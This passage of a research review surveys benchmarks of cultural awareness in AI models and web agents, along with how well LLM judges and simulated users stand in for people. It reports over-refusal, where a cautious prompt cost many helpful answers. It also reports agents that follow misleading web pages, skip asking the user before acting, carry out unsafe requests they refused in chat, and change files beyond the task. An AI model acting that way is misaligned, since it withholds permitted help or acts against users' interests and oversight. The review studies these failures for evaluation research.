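In ordinary use, the loss in GPT-4's shopping results could outweigh the gain. If one shopping request in 100 broke a norm, then out of 1,000 requests, GPT-4 would detect about three more of the ten that broke one but give about 190 fewer helpful responses to the other 990. The real loss would probably be smaller, because CASA's suitable requests involve the same sensitive occasions as the unsuitable ones, while an everyday request, such as one for batteries, does not. A developer would still need to test the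 prompt on everyday requests before using it.

Further training evidently improved the chatbot's answers, but it also made the agent less helpful and no more likely to mention a broken norm. Qiu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 or 10,000 questions and answers about cultural practices. As a chatbot, the version trained on 1,000 mentioned the broken norm in 37.6% of shopping requests, up from 20.1%. As an agent with the original prompt, it did so in 9.9%, down from 12.2%. Its helpfulness as an agent fell from 84.8% to 63.8% on shopping and from 83.4% to 44.0% on the forum.

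Training the GPT-3.5 agent on 10,000 examples raised its awareness on the forum from 9.0% to 15.5%, but not on shopping. The effect on helpfulness is unclear because the article prints identical scores for this model and Llama 3.1 70B, and at least one set must be a mistake. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training and prompting complement each other. With the strongest prompt, however, the trained agent did better than the original GPT-3.5 on the forum (65.0% against 60.4%) but worse on shopping (40.7% against 44.9%).

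### When the page sells only clocks

The invented pages test whether an agent goes along with unsuitable content it finds. Qiu and colleagues published violation rates (lower is better) for the GPT models but not for Llama.

| Model | Shopping, original prompt | Shopping, strongest prompt | Forum, original prompt | Forum, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 31.9% | 57.4% | 56.6% |
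| GPT-4 | 34.8% | 40.2% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 12.1% | 47.5% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 32.9% |

The prompt that made GPT-4 much better at noticing unsuitable requests also made it more likely to use unsuitable pages. The prompt's two examples may be the reason. Both show the agent how to question a request that names an unsuitable item, but not how to question what a page offers when the request is acceptable.

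In one case, the user wrote that Chinese people often avoid giving clocks and asked for another gift. On a forum page headed "Clocks as Gifts? No Harmful Meanings Here!", GPT-4 began its recommendations with a clock bearing a personal message. The agent followed the page even though the request had stated the norm, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. A general tendency to trust websites could produce the same result. Testing agents on pages with false claims about non-cultural facts, such as battery sizes, would show how much of the problem is cultural.

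The shopping pages are also a harder test than a real shop, which would sell blankets as well as clocks. An agent on these pages can avoid a violation only by searching elsewhere, stopping, or asking for more details without choosing anything. GPT-4o's 46.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would pick a clock from an ordinary range of gifts. A fairer page would mix suitable and unsuitable items at similar prices.

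An agent can also have a low violation rate because it shops poorly. The version of GPT-3.5 trained on 10,000 examples had a rate of only 7.2%. But when the team read the responses that avoided violations, they found that models often searched for a phrase from the request without considering whether it would help, or gave up early. Even on 288 ordinary shopping and forum tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites that CASA is based on, GPT-4o succeeded only 9.6% of the time, GPT-4 6.4% and GPT-3.5 3.7%.

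Agents are now much better at using websites. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a different and newer set of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3%. An agent could use that skill to look for a better gift or to buy the clock more efficiently. We can't tell from CASA's results which is more likely.

### Newer models and agents

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CASA with web agents from 2025 or 2026. *WorldBench* (2026) tests agents on culturally specific work, but the tasks are office tasks. The newer evidence on broken norms comes from chatbots and from agents in other settings.

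*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest successor, CROSS, which uses many of the same norms but tests chatbots and moves the unsuitable item from the text into a picture. In one example, a user wants a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and asks where to buy the items in a photograph. The photograph shows wine glasses, and alcohol is illegal in Iran. GPT-4o recognised the norm in 20.3% of the English requests based on CASA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 21 models, did so in 61.8%. More reasoning hardly helped OpenAI's o1, which scored 28.1% with little reasoning and 30.1% with a lot.

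These scores suggest that by mid-2025 the best chatbots noticed far more of the norms than GPT-4o did. They may not do so as agents, because more recent models still behave differently when they act. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models either judged a proposed action or faced the same scenario as a task to carry out with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user first in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%. The scenarios aren't about culture, and the experiment doesn't identify which difference between the two settings caused the drop. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar problem with unsafe requests, where models went ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

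Agents can also meet norms they could not have learned from training data. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated cafés and shops with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to leave by. Other characters sometimes broke a rule and received a visible penalty. The best model completed its task without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. The models learned something from their own penalties but little from watching other characters.

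The best recent evidence on norms that models almost certainly know comes from *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes, each seen through the eyes of a character with an everyday goal. For instance, a character trying to reach a place across the road could use the crossing or walk straight through the traffic. The models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

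This is a matched comparison of how much prompting the models need. The norms include queueing and asking before taking someone's belongings, so the models probably knew them despite the low score. But the models still failed to comply in more than a third of trials when they were given the exact rule, so failing to notice a norm can't explain all of the failures. NormAct's norms aren't specific to particular countries, and a model playing a character in a street scene has to interpret a picture, which CASA's shopping agents don't.

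Zhao and colleagues also compared different kinds of help for Gemini 3 Pro. Without help, it followed the norm 21.6% of the time. Five general norms from a large database raised this only to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant people and objects, with no mention of a rule, raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached with the exact rule. A person chose which details to describe, so the description also hinted at what mattered. The database norms may not have fitted the scenes, since nobody checked their relevance. Even so, Gemini could usually work out the right behaviour once someone had pointed out the relevant details.

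## Do agents handle everyday tasks as well in other countries and languages?

CASA tests whether an agent notices that a request breaks a norm, but most of the work people give to agents involves no taboo. A care coordinator in Lyon who asks an agent to check an expense claim needs the right amount in the right file. The agent can still fail by misreading her French or by writing the amount in a way that looks wrong to French readers.

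Evaluators test agents across countries and languages in two main ways. Some translate English tasks, as with exams such as MMLU. This keeps the problem the same in every language but leaves its content foreign, so the French version of a task might still be about an American claim in dollars. Others write separate tasks for each country. The French task is then about a realistic French claim, but it's hard to know whether it is as difficult as the American task.

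### Office work in eight settings

*WorldBench* has 1,600 tasks, 200 for each of eight settings: American English, British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. For each setting, local writers invented 20 personas, each with a job and a location, and wrote 80 tasks for them. An automated process then generated more personas and tasks in the same language. Forty local residents per setting checked whether the tasks were realistic and could be solved with the files provided.

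The agent works with spreadsheets, documents, emails and calendars. Each task comes with 15 to 20 distractor files, such as outdated copies of the file the agent needs. The main score, constrained task success, counts a task only if the result passes every check and all other files remain unchanged.

In one Italian task, Giulia, an office manager in Bologna, asked the agent to mark a building case as expired in this year's register of deadlines. The agent first marked the case in an old copy of the register, then found the current one and marked it there too. The current register was correct, so the agent passed the task's check, but it scored zero because it had also changed the old copy.

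Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 49.2%. It passed the checks on 59.3% of the tasks and left the other files intact on 82.5%. The table gives the main score for six of the models. Companies have since released stronger models.

| Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 58.4% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 28.6% | 13.8% |
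| UK English | 56.8% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 43.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Spanish | 49.9% | 48.9% | 47.0% | 39.7% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Italian | 49.1% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 40.4% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| French | 47.7% | 46.9% | 45.5% | 39.7% | 21.8% | 9.8% |
| Portuguese | 46.9% | 45.7% | 44.5% | 36.8% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| German | 46.2% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 35.4% | 23.5% | 10.3% |
| Chinese | 38.6% | 38.8% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 18.0% | 13.8% |
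| **Average** | 49.2% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 24.1% | 11.6% |

### Why the gap isn't a measure of culture

On WorldBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 20 points lower in Chinese than in US English, but the two settings used different tasks. The team balanced the settings by topic, file type, type of check and number of steps in the reference solution, but this doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. The team also warns against treating the score differences as causal effects of language. Human scores could show whether the Chinese tasks are harder for people too, but WorldBench doesn't include any.

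The published examples also require little cultural knowledge. To check the expense claim in Lyon, the agent looks up the mileage rate in a spreadsheet, multiplies €0.38 by 112 kilometres and reports the result. In a British example, it compares a pharmacy's delivery note with its stock ledger. But the agent must follow local conventions. The correct answer to the French task is "42,56", with a decimal comma, so an agent that writes "42.56" fails even though its arithmetic is right.

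Mistakes like this could explain much of the gap. The team inspected 400 failures and found that the agent had used another country's conventions, such as American date order in an Italian document, in 6.8% of the English failures and 21.4% of the non-English ones. Across the nine models in the main results, agents failed about 64% of English tasks and 71% of non-English tasks. If the inspected failures are typical, wrong conventions were the main problem in about 4% of all English tasks and 15% of all non-English tasks. That 11-point difference is larger than the overall gap of seven points. The models could probably answer a direct question about whether French uses a decimal comma, so the problem may be in applying such knowledge, but the team didn't test the knowledge separately.

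Most failures were unrelated to the country. In 24.6% of the failures inspected, the agent edited a file that resembled the right one. In 19.1%, it kept rereading the same file, and in 17.8% it used a system command that was too broad when a safer tool was available. Agents also ran out of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 30-step limit on 10% of tasks, and EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model, reached it on 58%. Raising the limit to 50 improved the scores of the six models tested by at most 1.9 points, so most of these agents were stuck rather than short of steps.

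Comparing models within one setting is safer because they all face the same tasks. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 2.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro in US English but 4.9 points above it in Chinese. The smaller Qwen3-4B did equally well in both settings, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.5% to 9.5%. If the only difference were that the Chinese tasks were harder, the Qwen models should have dropped as much as the others. The Qwen models' training probably helped with the language, the local conventions or both, although the 4.9-point lead over Gemini is only about ten tasks.

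### English tasks in translation

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated the instructions for 805 English tasks into 11 languages but left the tools and documents in English. This is similar to writing to an agent in Korean at a company that keeps its files in English. The tasks closest to everyday use are 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves reading web pages and documents. With OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, the agent answered 47.4% of these correctly in English and 35.8% on average in the other languages. Scores on programming and mathematics tasks, which consist largely of code and symbols, fell by less than two points.

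In *X-WebAgentBench*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) translated shopping requests and an online shop's product pages into 14 languages, with 200 requests in each. An agent gets partial credit for buying a product that meets some of the requirements. GPT-4o, the best of the five main models, averaged 37.1 out of 100. Its scores ranged from 18.5 in Thai to 43.2 in Turkish, and it did better in Swahili (42.1) than in German (34.6).

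Wang and colleagues report that performance is more than 20 points lower in other languages than in English. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the English score comes from another study that used the original shop, while Wang and colleagues used a simplified version with about 211 products per request.

The two benchmarks share six languages apart from English:

| Language | GAIA questions in MAPS, o1 | GAIA questions in MAPS, GPT-4o | X-WebAgentBench, GPT-4o |
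|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.3% | 40.1% | – |
| Chinese | 40.8% | 36.4% | 41.7 |
| German | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.6 |
| Russian | 39.1% | 32.7% | 36.4 |
| Hindi | 34.0% | 32.0% | 36.8 |
| Spanish | 35.0% | 30.2% | 37.3 |
| Arabic | 31.6% | 29.0% | 41.3 |

GPT-4o did best in Chinese on both benchmarks, but the ranking of the other five languages on one is the exact reverse of their ranking on the other. The differences are small, so chance may explain some of this. Still, if GPT-4o simply understood Arabic less well than German, Arabic should have scored lower on both. The scores evidently also depend on the tasks and how well they work in translation.

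Translating a task can change it in ways that are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a shopper who wants a yellow coat for less than 40 yuan, in a shop that still lists prices in dollars. One coat costs $18.92, well over 40 yuan, so an agent that converted the price would reject it.

The GAIA questions had similar problems. Native speakers judged about 7% of the translated questions they checked to be unanswerable. An agent that gets 47% right in English would lose about three percentage points from the unanswerable questions alone.

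Hofman and colleagues also tried translating the questions back into English before the agent saw them. This raised the average from 35.8% to 42%, recovering just over half of the loss. They take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages, but difficulty with the other language can't easily explain it, because the agent was now reading English. More likely, two rounds of translation had damaged some questions, or some answers were lost when the team translated them back for marking.

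A later audit, *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), revised the GAIA questions in five languages, checking that each question still matched its answer and made sense in its new cultural context. Success rates rose by up to 32.7% compared with minimally edited translations. The best result came within 3.1% of English, but large gaps remained in many other cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent language gap was measurement error, so the 12-point loss in MAPS probably overstates how much worse the agent works in other languages.

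### Adapting the task as well as the words

Some newer benchmarks translate a shared set of tasks and also replace the names, places and currencies. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) does this for an English test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It changes New York's JFK airport to Haneda in Tokyo, dollars to yen, and the name Emma Kim to Kimura Tsubasa.

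GPT-5.6 Sol did not consistently do worse in Japanese than in English. On tasks that needed no repairs, it scored 9.8 points lower in Japanese for the airline, but 2.9 points higher for the shop and 5.8 points higher for the phone company. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost 30 to 37 points in all three. Some of that drop may be due to the simulated customers, which also followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

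Yano and colleagues compared their version, J-tau, with one made mainly by machine translation, using the *SEATauBench* method (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026). In the machine-translated shop, an LLM judge found the test itself at fault in 54 of the 342 attempts by the open model GLM-5.2, compared with four in J-tau. The main cause was that the tools had Japanese descriptions but still expected English input. Customers' names were also still in English in the database, while the conversation used Japanese script, so the agent couldn't find their records.

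These faults make Nguyen and colleagues' own results harder to interpret. They tested GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The average success rate was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language, but 51% when the tool descriptions, company policies and database were also translated. Agents may find tasks harder when these materials are translated, but the translation may also have broken some tasks. Nguyen and colleagues did convert translated input back into English before running the tools, and native speakers found few major errors in the translations they reviewed. It is more certain that changing only the language of the conversation made little difference on average.

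Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison for websites in *LoWAgent*. They built six sites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, and gave agents the same 450 text tasks in five languages. The sites ran on the same code and equivalent databases, and native speakers reviewed the translations.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
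|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |

Because the tasks match, most of these losses must come from the language or how the sites present it, so they aren't evidence that the agents misunderstood Bengali or Ethiopian customs. In one Bengali example, the agent searched for the right product but skipped the price filter and chose something too expensive. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the gaps might be smaller with more reasoning.

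For some agents, language matters less than ordinary obstacles on a website. When Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and an advertisement to each site, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from about 80% to below 20% in every language.

Adapted tasks can also show that agents mishandle a local convention, such as the order of names. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on the same 150 customer-service tasks in six languages, giving the callers local names. Average success in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. Korean and Chinese callers gave their family name first, and the agents often entered it as the given name when looking up the account. The OpenAI and Google agents found the right customer in 81% to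 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean calls.

Name order probably isn't the whole explanation. When Mandarin-speaking callers used English names in 30 shopping tasks, Gemini's success rate stayed at 53.3% and GPT's fell from 36.7% to 20.0%. The agents also missed more replies in Korean and interrupted more often in Mandarin.

### What each design can show

A translated test can show how much worse an agent does when only the language changes, as long as the tasks can still be solved and graded correctly. But it doesn't test whether the agent can handle forms, laws or office customs that aren't in the English original. An agent that handles an American expense claim equally well in English and French might still struggle with one from a French company.

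Locally written tasks can cover that kind of work and are useful for choosing between models for one country. For *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), native Korean speakers wrote and checked 300 difficult web-research problems. Leading models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved between 30.0% and 45.7% of them, while models from a South Korean government programme solved at most 10.3%. Every model faced the same problems, so a Korean developer can use that comparison directly. The leading models also did much worse than on BrowseComp, an earlier web-research test, but the questions are different, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder Korean material is for them.

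## How can a test be realistic and still reliable?

Choosing between translated and locally written tasks is one case of a wider trade-off between realism and reliability. Suppose a researcher watches real shoppers use an agent to buy presents for friends in China, which is as close to actual use as a test can get. Each shopper words the request differently, the shop's stock changes, and people disagree about which presents are suitable. If one model buys more clocks than another, the researcher can't easily tell why. Simulated shoppers make the sessions repeatable, but they may not write the way real people do. A quiz question removes all these differences, but it also removes the details that the model should have noticed for itself.

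Researchers can balance realism and reliability separately for each part of a test, so a realistic task can still have a fixed script or a simple scoring rule.

### What do people want help with?

For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people which tasks most need better cultural awareness from AI. Creative writing, translation, and emails and messages ranked highest. All three require the model to produce text, which a multiple-choice quiz can't test. The survey is only a rough guide, because the team recruited through social media and 44 of the 76 people who gave a region live in Canada or the United States.

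Real conversations can also guide what a test includes. Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label users' messages in ShareLM, a collection of chats that people have shared, and it labelled 24% of them as containing something cultural. The label was broad, since a request to translate a passage or add up prices in rupees could count. People also often disagree about what is cultural. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three native speakers labelling the same prompts scored between 0.24 in French and 0.57 in Korean. Benchmarks built only from obviously cultural requests will therefore miss some that matter, such as a routine work email.

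Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 general benchmarks and coded their ecological validity by asking whether a person would really use a model the way the benchmark does. They found that 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. About a third included partly realistic tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website.

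Very few benchmarks were checked to see whether their scores reflect performance in real use. The article reports that 31.2% were compared with a more realistic setting, but this figure seems to include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 were actually compared, for example by looking at performance both on a medical exam and in helping doctors in practice. Judging realism is also subjective. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement across all the questions was 0.52 after correcting for chance.

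### Whose culture does the test represent?

*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) classifies 105 text benchmarks by the groups they cover. Of these, 80 define groups by region and 61 by language, with some using both. Only 12 account for social class, 9 for age, 8 for religion and 7 for ethnicity.

Wu and colleagues also found that 102 of the 105 benchmarks focus on the majority view within a group. The other three are about opinions and values, so no benchmark on food, clothing or customs counts as covering diversity. The imbalance is real, but the method of classification probably exaggerates it, because they relied largely on how each benchmark is scored. A quiz about Tamil Hindus in Singapore could count as majority-focused simply because it has one correct answer per question.

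Their own example is a clock manufacturer that wants to sell in Taiwan, where the same belief about clocks as gifts exists. In a majority-focused answer, the model tells the company to avoid any mention of gifts. In a diversity-aware answer, it adds that some people follow the tradition more closely than others and suggests different marketing for each group. The second answer is more useful to the manufacturer, but a shopper who doesn't know the recipient's views may still do best to avoid the clock.

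Anthropologists have long objected to treating countries as cultures. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply that criticism to about 20 benchmarks. They argue that borders are the product of politics and colonial history, while customs cross borders and vary within them. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as the language of one "Middle Eastern culture". Small groups of annotators then represent everyone under the label, often without any record of the annotators' class, religion or generation.

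AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the country as one layer among several, alongside local, religious and migrant communities. This seems sensible because public holidays and official forms follow borders. They chose their benchmarks by hand and ran no models, so their article doesn't show how much scores would change with better-defined groups. Models' poor results on northern Saudi customs in SaudiCulture suggest that the change can be large for some users.

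Dividing raters into smaller groups also requires more raters. A team with 1,000 raters in 16 countries has about 62 per country. If it divides each country into two regions and three age bands, each group has about ten raters, too few to say much about any group. A test for one service can avoid this problem by covering only the groups that use the service.

### Who should write the questions?

Native speakers can write questions that a translator would not think of. In *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 63 Danish speakers wrote their own prompts, such as "can I serve herring on french bread?", and accepted or rejected the answers. They rated 1,038 answers from three small models based on Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

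All three models had learned to follow instructions from machine-translated Danish examples. Before that, one of them, SnakModel, had received extra training on ordinary Danish text. The table compares the participants' verdicts with the models' scores on four automatic tests.

| Model | Answers accepted | Danish proverbs | Danish citizenship test | Translated common-sense test | Translated question answering |
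|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, translated examples | 13.9% | 49.1 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, translated examples | 15.0% | 57.3 | 55.6 | 31.0 | 62.5 |
| SnakModel | 42.4% | 71.1 | 71.9 | 29.5 | 64.7 |

Participants accepted SnakModel's answers nearly three times as often as the other models'. SnakModel also scored well ahead on the proverb and citizenship tests, which were originally written in Danish. The models scored nearly the same on the two tests translated from English, so a developer who relied on those two would have had no reason to choose SnakModel. The comparison covered only three models, so it is more an illustration than a general result.

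The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of native versus translated training data. SnakModel was trained on the same kind of translated examples as the other two models, plus a large amount of Danish text, so the Danish text may have helped partly by adding more training data. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues do show that fluency wasn't the main problem, since participants rejected answers for wrong or incomplete facts and almost never for their language.

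Tasks written by native authors aren't always realistic either. Most participants asked directly for facts, and few described a situation in which the model would have to recognize a norm. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that such situations take much longer to write. Existing local tests can also leak into training data. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a later Danish benchmark, warns that the questions and answers of one Danish test circulate widely online, so models have probably trained on them. Local authors can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping some private.

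### What if several answers are acceptable?

The simplest scoring rule compares the model's answer with a single correct one. This rule can fail even on riddles, which have known solutions. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), native speakers and judges accepted some answers that an exact comparison had marked wrong. A list of acceptable answers, like the one in BLEnD's short-answer version, solves part of the problem.

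People in the same place can disagree about the correct answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize benchmarks, including CASA and NormAd, for treating the majority vote as correct and the other votes as noise. They recommend recording who disagreed and why.

One alternative is to compare the model's answers with the whole spread of people's answers. Suppose 70% of people in a city would mind receiving a clock and 30% wouldn't. A model that always predicts offence matches the majority but overstates how common that view is by 30 points, so a distributional score would penalise it. That penalty suits a model that forecasts opinion, but not one that gives advice. An adviser that matched the spread would recommend the clock to three shoppers in ten, and some of their friends would be offended. For advice, a better rule is to accept any reply that avoids the clock, or that mentions the belief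 and lets the shopper decide.

Researchers also need to know whether a group shares a view at all. Cultural Consensus Theory, a method from anthropology, estimates this from the pattern of agreement among people who answer the same questions. The researcher builds a matrix of how often each pair of people agrees beyond chance. If one shared set of beliefs explains most of the agreement, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its strongest pattern, will be much larger than the second. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, a ratio above 3 between the two. The method then estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to people who agree more with the rest.

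People can disagree on some questions even when the ratio is high. The same article applied the test to sets of four simulated people from each of 20 countries. The typical ratio was above 22, yet the four still split on about one scenario in ten. With the larger of the two models, they split on nearly one in three in some countries. A single answer key would mislead on those questions. A low ratio suggests that the group may need to be divided. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), for example, treats Japan and Germany as single-culture countries but Malaysia and the United States as multi-culture ones.

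### When do LLM judges agree with people?

Free-form answers have to be graded, and LLM judges are a cheap way to do it. On average, they often agree well with people. For *CURE* (2025), three people rated 400 answers that a judge had also scored, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81 across the measures. The judge differed sharply from them on 78 answers. The most common reason, in 38% of those cases, was a fine distinction between subgroups. In another 24%, the judge had mistaken length for sound reasoning.

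An automated judge can agree with people on average but fail for some communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared ratings of AI-generated illustrated stories by five judges, including GPT-5.5, with ratings by representatives of five African communities. For Luo stories, the correlations between the judges' and representatives' ratings were 0.82 to 0.89. For AmaXhosa stories, no judge's ratings correlated significantly with the representatives' after correction for multiple tests.

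A judge can be wrong about the level of quality as well as the order. The Xichangana representatives gave their community's stories an average of 24.5, while the judges gave them 60 to 69. (The representatives' scores were close together, which also makes a high correlation hard to reach.) A developer who trusted the judges would have thought these stories fairly good. GPT-5.5 and Kimi made the opposite error on Kikuyu stories, scoring them 14 to 16 points too low.

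Judges were also too strict in *The Culture Within* (2026), where people rated 59% of answers as following the documented norm and two judges rated about 49% that way. In CulturalRiddles, judges were slightly too lenient towards the strongest models. Two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. If people rejected 30% of Gemini's answers, these errors would raise its score by nearly three points, enough to change a close ranking.

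A lenient measure of agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In Uzor and colleagues' Igbo study, the judge's accuracy score was within one point of the linguist's 87.5% of the time, but the scale ran only from 0 to 2, so a judge that always answered 1 would have met that standard every time. A measure that corrects for chance put the agreement at only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The check on CultureConverse's judge also relied partly on agreement within one point, and the check on CASA's judge used only ten responses per measure.

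How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Jury Duty* (2026) gives the example of convenience-store food, which many Americans associate with low quality and many people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. A judge that matches American raters on a scene in a Shanghai convenience store may be poor at predicting what local people would think.

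Researchers should therefore check a judge separately for each community, using raters from that community and answers from several models, and report both the correlation and the average difference between the judge's scores and the raters' scores. Using two judges can help researchers decide which answers people should read. In CulturalRiddles, people disagreed more often about answers the judges disagreed on. But both judges can make the same mistake, so people should also score a random sample of the answers the judges agree on.

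Tests that need less judgment are better still. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more on visible behaviour, such as whether a model had refused, than on cultural sensitivity. A program can check whether an agent put a clock in the basket without any judge.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

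There is much less evidence on simulated users, and direct comparisons with real users on cultural tasks are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), which gave models a cultural persona, had them answer a questionnaire on personal values, and compared the results with those of subgroups within each community. The personas matched some subgroups more closely than others, and the best-matched subgroups varied by community and sometimes by model. A simulated "Indian user" may therefore act like one section of Indian society without the researcher intending it.

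The simulated user might still write realistic messages, since people with similar values can ask for help in very different ways. Researchers could test this by giving real people and simulated users the same goals and comparing how soon they mention a relevant detail, how often they correct the assistant, and when they give up.

A fixed script is sometimes a better choice than either. Every model receives exactly the same messages, so differences between models can't come from the user. The drawback is that a scripted message may not answer a question the model has just asked. This matters little in a short exchange about a gift, but it would spoil a long negotiation.

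### The case for static tests

Static tests can give more precise scores than realistic ones because they can include more questions. If a model succeeds on about half of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move its score by ten points either way. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about three points. Few teams can afford 1,000 realistic conversations marked by local people, but 1,000 quiz questions cost very little. Evaluators often ignore these margins. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

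A static test can also examine the pattern of a model's answers across countries, rather than check a list of facts. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes this approach. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the study gave eight models the same questions about nine areas of life in 170 countries. It recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer, and used these probabilities to calculate which countries the model treats as similar.

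Two numbers summarise the result for each area, one reflecting how many distinct patterns there are and the other how much countries resemble each other. Currencies have many patterns and little overlap. Religion has a few patterns that divide countries into blocks. Food should have many patterns with a good deal of overlap, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes. But all eight models treated food much like currency, as if countries had little cooking in common.

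The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned national dishes as separate, stereotyped labels. The human evidence is less clear. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They also put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, and convenience foods near the opposite end. The rankings measure what people expect, not what they eat. The "every" in the article's title covers eight open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including the very old GPT-2, so larger closed models may do better.

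This static measure helped to predict behaviour in conversation, which is the most useful finding for test design. Six models recommended breakfast recipes in 1,200 simulated chats, with GPT-4o playing the user from personas based on ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the static measure, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. Gemma, which was strong on older factual tests, did worse. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the chats and ranked the models much as the judge did, although they found the recipes repetitive. Their ratings are a check on the judge but not on the simulated user, and six models are too few to show that the static measure predicts behaviour reliably.

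Other static measures predict less well. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found that asking models to play a member of a culture brought their answers to one questionnaire closer to people's, but didn't consistently do the same for open-ended answers. Researchers therefore need to check each static test against the use it is meant to predict.

### One norm in five formats

A matched comparison could, for example, test the belief about clocks as a quiz item, an open question, a dialogue, an image task and an agent task. The dialogue would have two versions, one with all the details in a single message and one with the same details spread over three.

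| Format | What the model receives | Compare with | What a worse result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz item | "Which of these is an unlucky gift in China?" and four items: a clock, a blanket, tea and a toy | – | The model doesn't know the belief |
| Open question | "What do many people in China associate with a clock given as a present?" | Quiz item | It recognises the belief but can't recall or explain it |
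| Dialogue, one message | A shopper describes a friend in China and asks which of the four items to buy | Open question | It knows the belief but doesn't notice that it applies |
| Dialogue, three messages | The same details, one at a time | One message | It loses or ignores a detail during the conversation |
| Image | The single message, with a photograph in place of the items' names | One message | It has trouble recognising the clock or connecting it with the belief |
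| Agent | The single message, with the four items on a shop page | One message | Acting as an agent makes it less likely to use the belief |

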